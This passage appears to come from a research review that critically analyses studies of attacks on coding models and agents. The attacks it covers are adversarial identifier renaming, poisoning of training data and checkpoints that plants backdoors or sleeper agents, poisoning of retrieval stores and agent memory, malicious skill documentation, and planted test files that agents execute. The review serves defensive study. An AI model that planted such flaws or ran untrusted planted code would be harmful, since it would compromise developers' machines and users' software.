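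When all six agents used the same open model, an average of 31.1% of attempts produced the target flaw. Random names produced it in 11.8% of attempts, and neutral names in 6.6%. The meaning of the names therefore seems to account for most of the effect.

The paper gives a rate of 0% for the original files because the researchers kept a file only if the agent avoided the flaw in all ten attempts at the original version. A file that leads to the flaw 6.6% of the time would pass that test about half the time, so the result for neutral names could be no different from the true rate for unedited files. Random and neutral names are therefore a better baseline than zero.

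Two other choices probably raised the rates. The researchers used only renamed files that had already produced the flaw once in a trial, usually with the same agent and model. They also counted a success whenever static analysis reported the flaw, without testing whether it could be exploited.

Across ten models in three of the agents, the average success rate was 22.3%, but the results varied enormously:

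| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.0% | 30.0% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |

Each combination includes about ten renamed files on average, so some of this variation is noise. The harness may also matter, since the same model behaved very differently in different agents. All ten models were small or inexpensive, so it is unclear how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

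Names that made one model write the flaw often made other models write it too, sometimes in every attempt. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the researchers had screened the original files only with the first model, so the other models might have written the same flaw with the original names.

A one-sentence instruction to avoid known types of flaw made little difference. It lowered the average rate from 22.3% to 19.2%, but the rate rose in 15 of the 30 combinations of agent and model. Seven security scanners found none of the target flaws in the renamed files because the files didn't contain them.

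Chang and colleagues also ran XOXO on their own tasks, where it succeeded only 2.1% of the time. They used 200 queries, compared with thousands in the original study. If 200 was the limit for each file, the formula above, with the same *q* of 1 in 5,800, would predict a success rate of about 3%. The low rate is therefore weak evidence that newer models have become immune, but it suggests that an attacker limited to a short search would usually fail.

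### Ordinary edits and chosen ones

*AgentXploit* (2026) gives an idea of how much behaviour-preserving edits matter when nobody has chosen them to cause harm. The paper is about an agent that searches AI software for vulnerabilities, and one of its tests used 20 such tasks. The researchers renamed functions, classes and variables, removed comments and moved the relevant file. They then ran the agent three times on each version:

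| Result in 60 pairs of runs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Succeeded before and after the edits | 39 |
| Succeeded only before | 4 |
| Succeeded only after | 2 |
| Failed both times | 15 |

The success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3%, a difference of two runs, which chance could easily explain. Finding flaws is a different task from writing secure code, so this isn't a direct test of XOXO.

*RepoMirage* (2026) reports a much larger effect from changes to repositories. Agents fixed fewer real bugs after the changes, but they also had to open an average of 13.2 files instead of 4.8. The changes were designed to make agents gather more context, so the result is weak evidence of how sensitive agents are to names alone.

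Small average effects are compatible with XOXO's high success rates, because XOXO searches at length for the rare names that do harm. If a model is almost equally likely to include a check or leave it out, a slight change anywhere in its context may determine which it does, even if the new name has nothing to do with security. This would also explain why the altered names in the three vulnerability cases seem so arbitrary.

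If that is what happens, some edits should also make insecure answers secure. XOXO's success rate doesn't count those cases. Ordinary renaming would then do little harm on average, because its good and bad effects would largely cancel out.

Imitation works differently, because an insecure example pushes the model towards the particular flaw it contains. NameTrap falls between imitation and XOXO. Its files contain no flaw to copy, but the names give the model false information about how the project works, which might mislead a human programmer too.

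### Training against renamed code

Ideally, a model would give equally secure answers whatever names appear in its context. Štorek and colleagues tried to train for this with adversarial fine-tuning, which adds edited examples to the training data. Their search still succeeded at least 87% of the time afterwards, and they conclude that the method is ineffective against XOXO.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The test used three small classifiers that label C functions as defective or not, and they were right only about 62% of the time before any attack. For one, training lowered the attack success rate from 97.8% to 87.4% and made the search take 2.5 times as many queries. For the other two, the rate rose slightly, perhaps by chance. None of the three writes code, so we can't tell from this test whether a large code-writing model could learn to ignore irrelevant names. The reinforcement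 learning that Nam and colleagues used against wrong answers in the context worked much better, though on a different problem.

Software could also replace descriptive names with neutral ones before the model reads the code. Štorek and colleagues warn that this might make the model's output considerably worse, because names carry much of the information about what code is for.

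## Examples planted in training data, retrieval stores and agent memory

An attacker can also plant an example outside the victim's project: in a model's training data, in a separate collection of code that an assistant searches, or in records of earlier tasks that some agents reuse as examples. These places differ in how much access the attacker needs, how soon the example takes effect and how hard it is to remove.

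### Poisoned training data

Schuster and colleagues (2021) attacked two early autocomplete systems, one of them built on the language model GPT-2. They added insecure files to the training data that repeated the same flaw in the same kind of context. When a programmer was about to encrypt something, for example, the poisoned model would suggest ECB, a weak encryption mode, because it had learned that this was the usual way to continue such code.

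Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues point out in *TROJANPUZZLE* that the attack left the flawed code in plain view in the training files, so a developer could find it by static analysis and discard those files. When they tried this on their own version of the attack, a single rule from the scanner Semgrep identified every poisoned file.

They then designed two attacks to survive such a filter. Both kept the flawed code out of the parts of a file that scanners usually check, and the second, TrojanPuzzle, never included the complete flawed code at all. The researchers fine-tuned models with 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, then asked for completions in programs the models hadn't seen. They averaged the results over four types of flaw. For the smaller model, with 0.2% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the results were:

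| Attack | Prompts with an insecure suggestion among 10 | Among 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code in plain view | 41.9% | 56.9% |
| Covert | 41.3% | 54.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.4% | 38.5% |

Hiding the code from the scanner barely reduced the attack's success rate, but leaving out part of the code halved the rate for ten suggestions.

These figures are percentages of prompts, and a prompt counts even if nine of its ten suggestions were secure, so they are a poor guide to how often a programmer would see a flawed suggestion. For Covert, the share of individual suggestions that were insecure could be anywhere from about 4% to 41%. Poisoning also seems to have changed the model's behaviour strongly on some prompts and hardly at all on others. If every suggestion had the same independent chance of being insecure, a rate of 41% for ten suggestions would imply 93% for fifty, but the actual figure,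 in the second column, was 55%.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, noted two defences that would still work against these attacks. Developers can strip comments and similar text from the files before training, which removes the planted code. They can also scan what the model suggests, because a successful attack ends with openly insecure code on the programmer's screen. The researchers' own attack, CodeBreaker, used GPT-4 to rewrite flawed code so that it kept its flaw but no longer matched the patterns that scanners look for. According to their comparison, the defences perform as follows:

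| Attack | Static analysis of training files | Removing comments before training | Static analysis of suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | Catches it | No effect | Catches it |
| Covert | Misses it | Stops it | Catches it |
| TrojanPuzzle | Misses it | Stops it | Catches it |
| CodeBreaker | Misses it | No effect | Misses it |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 also recognised the flaws from the three earlier attacks when asked to review the code, but missed CodeBreaker's.

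For the poisoned dataset in the last row, Yan and colleagues used only versions that all five of their static analysis tools had missed, so it was certain to evade those tools. The result proves that such versions exist but does not measure what share of flawed code would get past a filter. Filtering is still a weak defence, because Yu and colleagues found that static analysis also misses many flaws that nobody has tried to disguise.

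All three studies poisoned fine-tuning data, a fairly small set that a company might assemble from public repositories. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since studied poisoning in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They test poisoning by demonstration as well as by declaration, and include an attack aimed at remote code execution, in which a computer runs an attacker's commands.

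### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for agents

A programmer using autocomplete could reject a bad suggestion, but an agent can run commands, so a poisoned model might do harm before anyone reads the code it writes.

*Trained to betray*, a November 2026 report by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, describes attacks on post-training, the later stage that turns a general model into a useful agent. The attacks use poisoned datasets or model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), both of which developers often download. Either can trigger remote code execution and other malicious activity by the agent.

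ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* divides the threat similarly but adds an entry point between the two. Developers often have one model carry out tasks, then train another on records of its work. An attacker who controls part of the first model's working environment can make it produce bad records, which become training examples for the second.

A checkpoint can be poisoned without planted examples. In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers edited fewer than ten neurons to turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until it meets a trigger. Searching the training data would not reveal this tampering, but inspecting the weights may. The researchers found that frontier agents could identify the anomalous edits.

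The trigger can be the codebase itself rather than a secret word. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models trained to repair vulnerabilities. They repaired code from ordinary projects correctly. On code from the Linux kernel, they made the same kind of repair but also added one harmless line. The kernel's file paths and coding style triggered the addition, so a team that tested the models on any other project would have seen only good repairs.

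Poisoned models are hard to detect mainly because they behave normally under almost all conditions (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's February post also cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove poisoned behaviour. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft has identified three practical signs of a poisoned model.

Further training can even make the problem worse. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used planted examples to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call a tool that the attacker controlled. After this stage, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2% of cases, so a tester might need 500 attempts to see it once. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with clean data and a reward that had not been tampered with, then raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on held-out ones.

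The attacker's tool gave correct answers, so a model earned more reward by calling it than by working alone. Its answers could also give the model biases, such as a preference for a brand, that remained when the model called no tools. AI auditors had trouble finding the pattern, and only 4.5% of their alarms were correct.

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily amplify a planted habit. If an insecure way of opening files passes the same tests as a secure one, it earns no extra reward. But tests that check only whether code works wouldn't penalise the insecure way either, so training would put no particular pressure on the model to drop it.

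### Planted examples in a retrieval store

A planted example in a retrieval store takes effect much sooner than one in training data. Retrieval-augmented code generation adds code from the store to the model's context without further training, so the example can influence the output on the first matching request.

Two things have to happen for the attack to work. The search must return the planted example, and the model must reproduce its flaw:

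$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both parts. Their store held 12,053 secure functions in C, C++, Java and Python, each the repaired version of a function with a known vulnerability. In the first scenario, the attacker knew what the developer would request and added between one and nine vulnerable functions that closely matched the request. The search returned one example, and the model wrote the requested function. Another language model judged whether that function was vulnerable.

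With a search that compares meanings, the share of vulnerable functions was:

| Model | No planted examples | One | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 34% | 37% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 25% | 44% | 50% |

In the paper, a single planted example raised the share of CodeLlama's functions that were vulnerable from 29% to 48%, an increase of 19 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 48% includes the 29% baseline.

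However, the search returned the planted example for only 38% of requests. If the other requests were unaffected, retrieving the example raised the rate of vulnerable code by about 50 percentage points for CodeLlama and about 42 for GPT-4o. These effects are much larger than the 6.3 points in CASE-Bench, where the context also contained the safeguard.

The planted example was also unusually relevant. The requests described functions from the same dataset that filled the store, so the store already contained a secure answer to each one. The attacker's best match would often be the vulnerable version of the same function. With three of the four models, the generated code scored at least 0.75 out of 1 for similarity to the original, which suggests that the models mostly adapted the code they were shown. The experiment therefore resembles the one by Huang and colleagues, in which the commented-out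 code was a copy of the original answer. This close match may also explain why further planted examples added so little, since the secure and vulnerable versions competed for a single place in the context.

The judge's accuracy was 77–81% when people checked its work. If it was right 79% of the time on both secure and vulnerable code, CodeLlama's true rates would be about 14% without a planted example and 47% with one, a difference of 33 points instead of 19.

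Lin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a search that matches words, and those results are harder to explain. This search found far fewer of the planted examples. With nine in the store, it returned one for just 7% of requests, yet the share of vulnerable code rose by 11 points for Llama-3 and 10 points for CodeLlama. The planted examples can't have caused an increase larger than the share of requests they reached, so something else must have contributed, perhaps inconsistent judging. It may have affected the first set of results too.

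In the second scenario, the attacker didn't know what developers would request and had to plant vulnerable versions of common functions, which was far less efficient. With the search by meaning, planted examples equal to 20% of the store (about 2,400 functions) raised CodeLlama's rate from 29% to 36%. Reaching 42% took about 12,000 planted examples, one for every function in the store, while an attacker who knew the request needed only seven.

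When the attacker knew the request, showing the models three examples instead of one slightly increased the average share of vulnerable code, from 46% to 49%.

### A 2026 successor with purpose-built examples

Lin and colleagues took their examples from existing vulnerabilities, which won't always suit the request an attacker is targeting. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, instead wrote an example for each expected request by adding a chosen flaw to secure code for the task. They planted 85 such examples, covering ten CWE classes in Java and C, in a store with 12,053 secure entries. The attacker could only publish code that the store's owner might later collect, and had no access to the store, the search or the model.

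For each of the 85 requests, the search returned three examples. An attack succeeded if the planted one was among them and a language model judged that the new code had the chosen flaw:

| Model | No defence | With security guidance in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 34 of 85 (40%) |
| Code Llama 13B | 79 of 85 (93%) | 60 of 85 (71%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 of 85 (80%) | 51 of 85 (60%) |

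When the researchers replaced the planted examples with secure counterparts, Code Llama still wrote the chosen flaw in 25 of 85 cases. The planted examples therefore added 54 flawed programs, or 64 percentage points. The other two models have no such baseline.

CodeGuarder, the defence in the right-hand column, retrieves advice about relevant vulnerabilities and adds it to the context. It helped every model, but many attacks still succeeded, much as they did with the reminders that Sun and colleagues gave to coding agents. With both the planted examples and the defence, Code Llama wrote more than twice as many flawed programs as it did with neither.

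The attack's success depended very little on deceptive text. The planted examples carried comments that misrepresented their security, but removing those comments only reduced the number of cases in which the attack on Code Llama worked from 79 to 77. The model was following the code, so a filter that checks comments for suspicious claims would remove little of the danger.

The search found all 85 planted examples, but this was an easy test because each request described the function in its planted example. Rewording the requests reduced the number of successes only from 79 to 78. A better test of the attack's reach used 50 tasks that the attacker hadn't anticipated, though they involved the same types of flaw. The search returned a planted example for eight of these tasks, and six of the eight resulting programs were flawed. Eight cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, and some of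 the six programs might have been flawed even without the planted examples.

Gadey and colleagues report an average success rate of 97% on four types of flaw with Code Llama, compared with 67% in the study by Lin and colleagues. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because Lin and colleagues showed the model only one retrieved function, which was often a secure one. Better examples may also explain part of the difference.

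The results also depended heavily on the choice of judge. The main judge found the flaw in 80% of Qwen's programs, while a smaller model found it in 100% of the same programs. With the defence, they found it in 40% and 61%. Nobody ran exploits. All three models were fairly small and ran with their built-in reasoning turned off. Stronger models are probably not immune, given Sun and colleagues' results on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the rates may differ for them.

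The risk to a development team depends on what its store contains. GitLab's vector search covers a team's own projects, so planting an example there requires the same access as planting it in the repository. A team that fills its store with public code gives outsiders a chance to plant examples, and neither study assumed that anyone would inspect each entry first.

### Records of past runs

Some agents build a retrieval store from their own work. After a successful task, the software saves a record of the request and how the agent handled it, then shows that record to the agent as an example when a similar request arrives. A run on a real project can take up tens of thousands of tokens, most of them from abandoned attempts, so *REM* (2026) proposes that coding agents store only the structure of the solution. It also warns that a recalled run left in the context biases every later step towards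 that run's solution, and should be removed once it is no longer needed.

That bias is useful when the old solution was good. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) planted records that described bad solutions as successes. The researchers tested a data analysis agent from MetaGPT, an open framework, running GPT-4o. The agent's memory held 100 ordinary records and 10 that recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping a validation step and marking it as passed. The planted records looked like notes on how an earlier task had gone well, and none of them gave the agent an order.

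The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. Of the 48 records it retrieved, 23 (47.9%) were planted, although planted records made up only 9.1% of its memory. The agent searched once by words and once by meaning and used the results of both, so either search could retrieve a planted record.

This measures exposure, comparable to the 38% of requests in which the search returned a planted example in the study by Lin and colleagues. Srivastava and He say that the agent went on to adopt the unsafe shortcuts, but they don't report how often, so the effect on an agent's work could be anything from slight to severe. They also wrote both the records and the requests. In a memory with thousands of real records, the planted ones would have more competition for retrieval.

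The planted records entered the memory because the agent read a document and ran the code in it. An attacker who can make an agent run code already has more direct ways to do harm, but the records would continue to be retrieved after the document was gone, in later sessions and for other users of the same store.

Other attacks need less. *ExpGuard* (2026) cites cases in which attackers poisoned an agent's memory using only ordinary requests. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, separates three ways to do it:

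- In content poisoning, the attacker controls the text that goes into memory.
- In evidence poisoning, the agent writes its own memory, but from unreliable experiences that the attacker influenced.
- In scope poisoning, the agent sees an approach in only some of the relevant situations and draws a rule that is too broad.

Srivastava and He propose two defences, neither of which they tested. In the first, an agent signs each record it makes after a validated success and ignores records without a valid signature. This should stop an outsider from inserting finished records, but a record of a real run would carry a genuine signature even if the agent had copied a flaw during that run. The second scores each retrieved record for risk and drops the dangerous ones. *ExpGuard* likewise checks a record just before the agent reuses it, and keeps the original run as evidence.

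A bad record could also lead to more bad records, because if an agent imitates it and the result passes for a success, the software saves a new record with the same flaw. *MemoryDojo* (2026), which tests poisoning in five memory systems, keeps retrieved memories out of each new record so that old ones aren't copied. But the new record still includes the agent's own messages and actions, which may follow the bad example. *SkillJack* (2026) examines a further step, in which software turns poisoned experience into a lasting skill.

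Whether an agent picks up a bad habit may depend on what it gains from it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested agents that rewrite their own tools to score better on a set of programming tasks. When the tasks merely allowed code with a backdoor, neither of the two models tested developed a tool that wrote it by default. When the tests required the backdoor, one model still developed no such tool. The other, Qwen3.5-397B, did in one of two runs, and its best version put the backdoor into 12 of 30 later solutions. A subtler set of tasks worked better, leading agents to load configuration files in an unnecessarily permissive way and to keep doing so on later tasks where the safe method would have been enough.

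### Access, persistence and removal

| | Training data | Retrieval store | Records of past runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Publish code or data that a model's developer collects, or supply a checkpoint | Write to a source that the store indexes | Influence a task that the agent records, or write to its memory |
| When the example takes effect | After the next round of training | Once the store has indexed it | On the next similar task |
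| How long it lasts | As long as anyone uses the weights, and possibly through further training | Until someone deletes the entry | Across sessions, until someone deletes the record |
| How to remove it | Retrain on clean data, or replace the model | Delete the entry and update the index | Delete the record and anything derived from it |

Attackers who plant examples in training data can reach the most people but have the least control over whether the attack works. One poisoned file could affect every user of a model, but the attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect it, that it will survive filtering or that enough copies will remain to have an effect. A company that uses a commercial model can do little about such an attack because it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model.

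A retrieval store is the easiest of the three to clean if someone knows which entry is bad. The team can test a suspect entry by running the same request with and without it, as Gadey and colleagues did. A similar test on a model's weights may require training a second model.

Agent memory is harder to clean than a retrieval store but easier than training data. Deleting one record is easy, but the agent may have since saved other records influenced by it. A team may have to trace these or delete everything saved after a certain date, including useful experience. In all three cases, the flawed code that agents have already written stays in the project.

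Records of where material came from would help with all of this. However, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes that signatures, hashes and similar records improve transparency but can't establish on their own that a component behaves safely. It also notes that poisoned pretrained models can stay poisoned when developers adapt them to new tasks.

### Real incidents

In 2024, a user reported that ChatGPT had recommended a fraudulent programming interface for Solana, a cryptocurrency network. The case is often mentioned as an example of poisoned training data, but the model might instead have learned of the service from an ordinary web page that advertised it, or found it through a web search. To show that planted code was responsible, investigators would have to find it in the training data and show that a model trained without it didn't make the same recommendation,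 and the user's report couldn't establish either.

Attackers have planted malicious code where developers and their agents would come across it. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign that used repositories disguised as ordinary web projects and as technical tests for job applicants. The attackers wanted developers to run the code, and the campaign did not depend on a model imitating it.

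NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports that AI programming tools such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor carried out one step of the Miasma worm's attack on Microsoft's GitHub repositories in June 2026. Again, the tools executed planted files rather than learning a coding pattern from them. An earlier wave had poisoned 32 software packages published under a Red Hat name. Those packages carried integrity signatures because the attackers had hijacked the credentials used to publish them.

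None of these cases shows that a planted example led a model to write flawed code for a victim. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a flaw copied from a planted example looks like any other programming mistake, and a team that finds one will usually fix it without asking what the agent had read. A team could investigate if its retrieval store or agent memory logged the entries used for each answer. Only the model's developer could do a similar check on training data.

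## Examples and test files that an agent runs

In the Miasma attack, AI programming tools ran planted files, whereas most of the experiments described so far ended once a model had written flawed code. A flaw copied into a product does no harm until the product is in use and someone attacks it, so a team has time to find it. The main victims are the product's users. Harmful code that an agent runs takes effect immediately on the developer's machine, where it may reach passwords, private files and other projects.

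An agent can run planted code by adapting an example that contains it or by executing a planted file directly. Suppose the shop's developer installs a skill for making sales reports and asks the agent for this month's figures. The skill's documentation includes sample code with a harmful step, and the agent copies that step into the code it writes and runs to produce the report. Now suppose the developer asks the agent to run the project's tests, and one of the test files is planted. The agent runs that file along with the rest, without copying anything from it and possibly without having read it.

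The cause of a successful attack is also easier to establish than in studies of insecure code, which need a baseline. An agent hardly ever sends a developer's passwords to a stranger on its own, so if it does so in an experiment, the planted file is almost certainly the cause.

### Code examples in skill documentation

An agent reads a skill's documentation to learn how to do a task, so it has good reason to follow the examples there. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillsMP, a public marketplace, offered more than 631,000 skills without a mandatory security review. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the marketplace had over 1.6 million by June.

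Qu and colleagues created 1,070 test skills with harmful code in their code examples or configuration templates (ready-made settings files). They tried every skill with eight combinations of harness and model, each time with an ordinary request to process a file using the skill. They assumed the developer had installed the skill and the agent had loaded it, so the results don't measure how often either would happen.

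Each trial could end in one of four ways. The agent refused, wrote the harmful code without running it, ran it, or stopped because of a technical error:

| Harness and model | Refused | Wrote it only | Ran it | Error | Wrote or ran it, share of all trials | Share of trials without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 919 | 119 | 25 | 7 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 876 | 154 | 26 | 14 | 16.8% | 17.0% |
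| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 835 | 77 | 142 | 16 | 20.5% | 20.8% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 700 | 120 | 115 | 135 | 22.0% | 25.1% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 603 | 69 | 290 | 108 | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 91 | 16 | 273 | 690 | 27.0% | 76.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 293 | 83 | 41 | 653 | 11.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 850 | 105 | 45 | 70 | 14.0% | 15.0% |

The paper's main result is that agents wrote or ran harmful code in 11.6–33.5% of trials. They ran it in 2.3–27.1% of trials. Writing harmful code without running it is much less severe. The developer may still run it later, but someone has a chance to notice it first.

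Errors affect the range as well. Codex has the lowest rate in the paper, but 61% of its trials failed for technical reasons such as timeouts, and the paper counts these in the total. Without them, as in the last column, Codex has the third-highest rate. OpenHands with MiniMax-M2.5, which had errors in 64.5% of trials, rises from 27% to 76%. The last column isn't necessarily more accurate, since errors may have been more common with some kinds of skill than others. We can't infer much from either configuration's results about how safe its model or harness is.

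Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, classified the outcomes, but two security experts reviewed a tenth of the cases and agreed with it closely. When a trial had a harmful outcome, the researchers repeated it at least three times and kept the result only if most of the repeats agreed. They don't describe a similar check for refusals, so they may have missed skills that work only some of the time.

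These percentages are averages over many different skills. The 2.3% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 means that 25 of the 1,070 skills worked, and each of those 25 worked more often than not across repeated runs. An attacker who tested skills first and published only the ones that worked could expect a success rate much higher than 2.3%.

### Planted examples compared with plain instructions

Qu and colleagues also tested injected instructions on one of the eight configurations, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. These were explicit plain-text commands to do something harmful after finishing the task. The agent carried out none of them in 1,070 trials, compared with 25 of the planted examples.

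That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With no successes in 1,070 trials, the true rate for these instructions is probably below 0.4%, while the 95% confidence interval for the planted examples is 1.6% to 3.4%. The paper's summary makes the contrast look larger than it was by comparing 0% with a range of 11.6–33.5%. The 0% covers only commands that the agent carried out in one configuration, whereas the range covers all eight configurations and includes code that agents wrote but didn't run.

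It is much less clear what we can conclude from the difference about examples and instructions in general. The researchers disguised their planted examples in several ways, but the instructions were undisguised commands of a kind that developers have trained models to refuse. The disguise might account for some or all of the 25 successes. Qu and colleagues didn't test the parts of the disguise separately, and they acknowledge that stronger instructions might narrow the gap.

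There is good reason to think it would. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) placed harmful instructions among the legitimate ones in skill files and report attack success rates of up to 80% with leading models. Their tasks, attacks and measures differed, so we can't conclude that instructions work better than examples. But agents clearly follow some harmful instructions in skills, although the 0% might suggest otherwise.

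Guo and colleagues later reported figures that seem to favour code. They generated malicious skills and ran them with the open agent OpenCode in an isolated environment, and 94.5% of those based on code passed their check, compared with 75.8% of those based on instructions. But an instruction-based skill also passed if the agent recognised the attack and refused, so the 75.8% is not an attack success rate. Many of the code-based skills contained scripts for the agent to run unchanged, so their success didn't depend on imitation.

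A fair comparison would keep the harmful action, the user request and the amount of disguise the same, and vary only whether the skill tells the agent what to do or shows it. Even then, the distinction would be unclear, because the user in the study by Qu and colleagues asked the agent to use the skill. An agent that then runs code from the documentation is imitating an example, but it is also doing more or less what the user asked.

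### How much depends on the model and the harness

Qu and colleagues tested three of the models in both Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source agent that relied on the model's own safety training in this study. GLM-4.7 ran harmful code from 290 skills in OpenHands, compared with 26 in Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 ran it from 115 skills in OpenHands and 25 in Claude Code.

The paper describes Sonnet's change as near zero and concludes that a harness's protections are almost redundant for a model with strong safety training. That conclusion doesn't fit the 4.6-fold increase in Sonnet's executions from Claude Code to OpenHands. The near-zero figure counts only skills that a model refused in Claude Code but ran in OpenHands, and these made up just five of Sonnet's 115 executions in OpenHands. Of the other 110 skills, Sonnet had run at most 25 in Claude Code and hit errors on at most seven, so it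 must have written harmful code for at least 78 without running it. For those skills, the model's safety training had already failed in Claude Code, and something else, perhaps a permission check, prevented the damage. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so the study can't identify which feature made the difference.

The models also tended to fail on different skills. In Claude Code, Sonnet wrote or ran harmful code from 144 skills, GLM from 180 and MiniMax from 219, but only 17 skills (1.6%) got all three to do so. Qu and colleagues suggest that teams could use several models to check one another.

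That overlap is small, but larger than it would be if the models failed independently of one another. In that case, the expected number would be

$$1070\times\frac{144}{1070}\times\frac{180}{1070}\times\frac{219}{1070}\approx 5$$

The actual number is more than three times as high, so some skills seem to be hard for all of these models. The 1.6% rate also applies only if a single refusal is enough to block a skill, and that rule would block any harmless skill that one of the models refused. The study didn't measure how often this would happen, because it tested only harmful skills.

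### Scanners and vendors' responses

Static analysis alone caught 971 of the 1,070 skills (90.7%). Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past models' safety training. A team that scanned skills before installing them would have avoided most of these attacks, unless the scanner raised so many false alarms that people ignored it.

Guo and colleagues tried general security tools on 4,000 popular skills that were presumably harmless, and at least one tool flagged 3,979 of them. The best scanner designed for skills found 98.4% of the code-based attacks but did much worse on attacks written as instructions, so malicious code may be easier to detect than malicious instructions. An attacker can also test a skill against a public scanner before publishing it, so catch rates measured on skills that weren't tested this way may be too optimistic.

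Qu and colleagues reported four security problems to vendors, who confirmed all of them and fixed two:

- For Codex, the problem was that its sandbox controls where the agent can write files, but can't tell whether a settings file in a permitted folder is harmful.
- Google confirmed a weakness in how Gemini CLI decides whether to trust a project in automated environments, and the product now strips some permissions there.
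- Anthropic acknowledged that Claude Code treats the content of a skill as executable instructions without a separate permission prompt.
- The OpenHands team added a warning to the model's standing instructions that content from a repository is untrusted. All three attacks used to test this change then ended in refusals.

Three cases are far too few to show how well the OpenHands warning works, given that agents ran harmful code in 678 trials with that harness. The confirmations also provide little evidence about imitation. For example, the Gemini CLI problem concerned permissions and would exist even if models never copied an example. The four cases do show that the researchers found real weaknesses in products that people use.

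Malicious skills in circulation seem to use a simpler method. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from public sources, and 86.3% presented a fake software component as something the agent had to install first. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so that figure may reflect the habits of a few attackers. Still, the collection contains little evidence that harmful code examples were common in real attacks by mid-2026.

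### Planted test and setup files

Qu and colleagues varied the attack and kept the user's request nearly constant. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead varied what the user asked for and how. They planted code in 20 real projects written in Python, JavaScript, C or Java. An attack succeeded if the planted code sent a particular file to a server the researchers had set up in an isolated test environment.

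The main experiment used Codex with GPT-5.4, which could run any command without asking for approval. Its 1,920 runs combined four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of guidance for the agent, 20 projects and two placements of the harmful code. The planted code was in a configuration file used for setup in the first task in the table below, and in a test file in the other three.

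| Task | Attack succeeded | Agent warned the user | Agent completed the task with no successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and start the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |

The attack succeeded about five times as often when the user asked for the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix. Both tasks used planted test files, so the request seems to account for most of the difference. An agent that fixes a bug may run only the tests related to it and never reach the planted file. This would also explain why agents fixing bugs rarely gave a warning.

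The comparison between setup and testing is harder to interpret because both the task and the type of file changed. Zhu and colleagues argue that the agent treated a setup file as something to check and test files as tools to use. In one project, it noticed the planted code during setup and warned the user. When asked to run that project's tests, it ran a planted file, tried to repair the failing tests and ran them again without mentioning the danger.

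### Files that the agent never read

The published rates also allow us to separate runs in which the agent read the planted file from those in which it didn't. These counts come from the third of the experiment in which the agent had no added guidance:

| Task | Attack succeeded after the agent read the file | Attack succeeded without the agent reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Install and start the project | 37 of 140 (26%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
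| Run the tests | 59 of 115 (51%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |

In 23 of the 119 successful attacks, the harmful code ran even though it had never entered the agent's context, so the agent can't have been imitating the code or obeying an instruction in the file. Training a model to recognise suspicious code wouldn't have helped in these cases unless the agent also learned to read code before running it.

During setup, the attack succeeded about half as often when the agent read the file as when it didn't. Reading the file gave the agent a chance to spot the problem, and only agents that had read it gave warnings. In the testing task, however, the attack succeeded more often when the agent had read the file, probably because agents that worked through more of the tests were more likely both to open the planted file and to run it.

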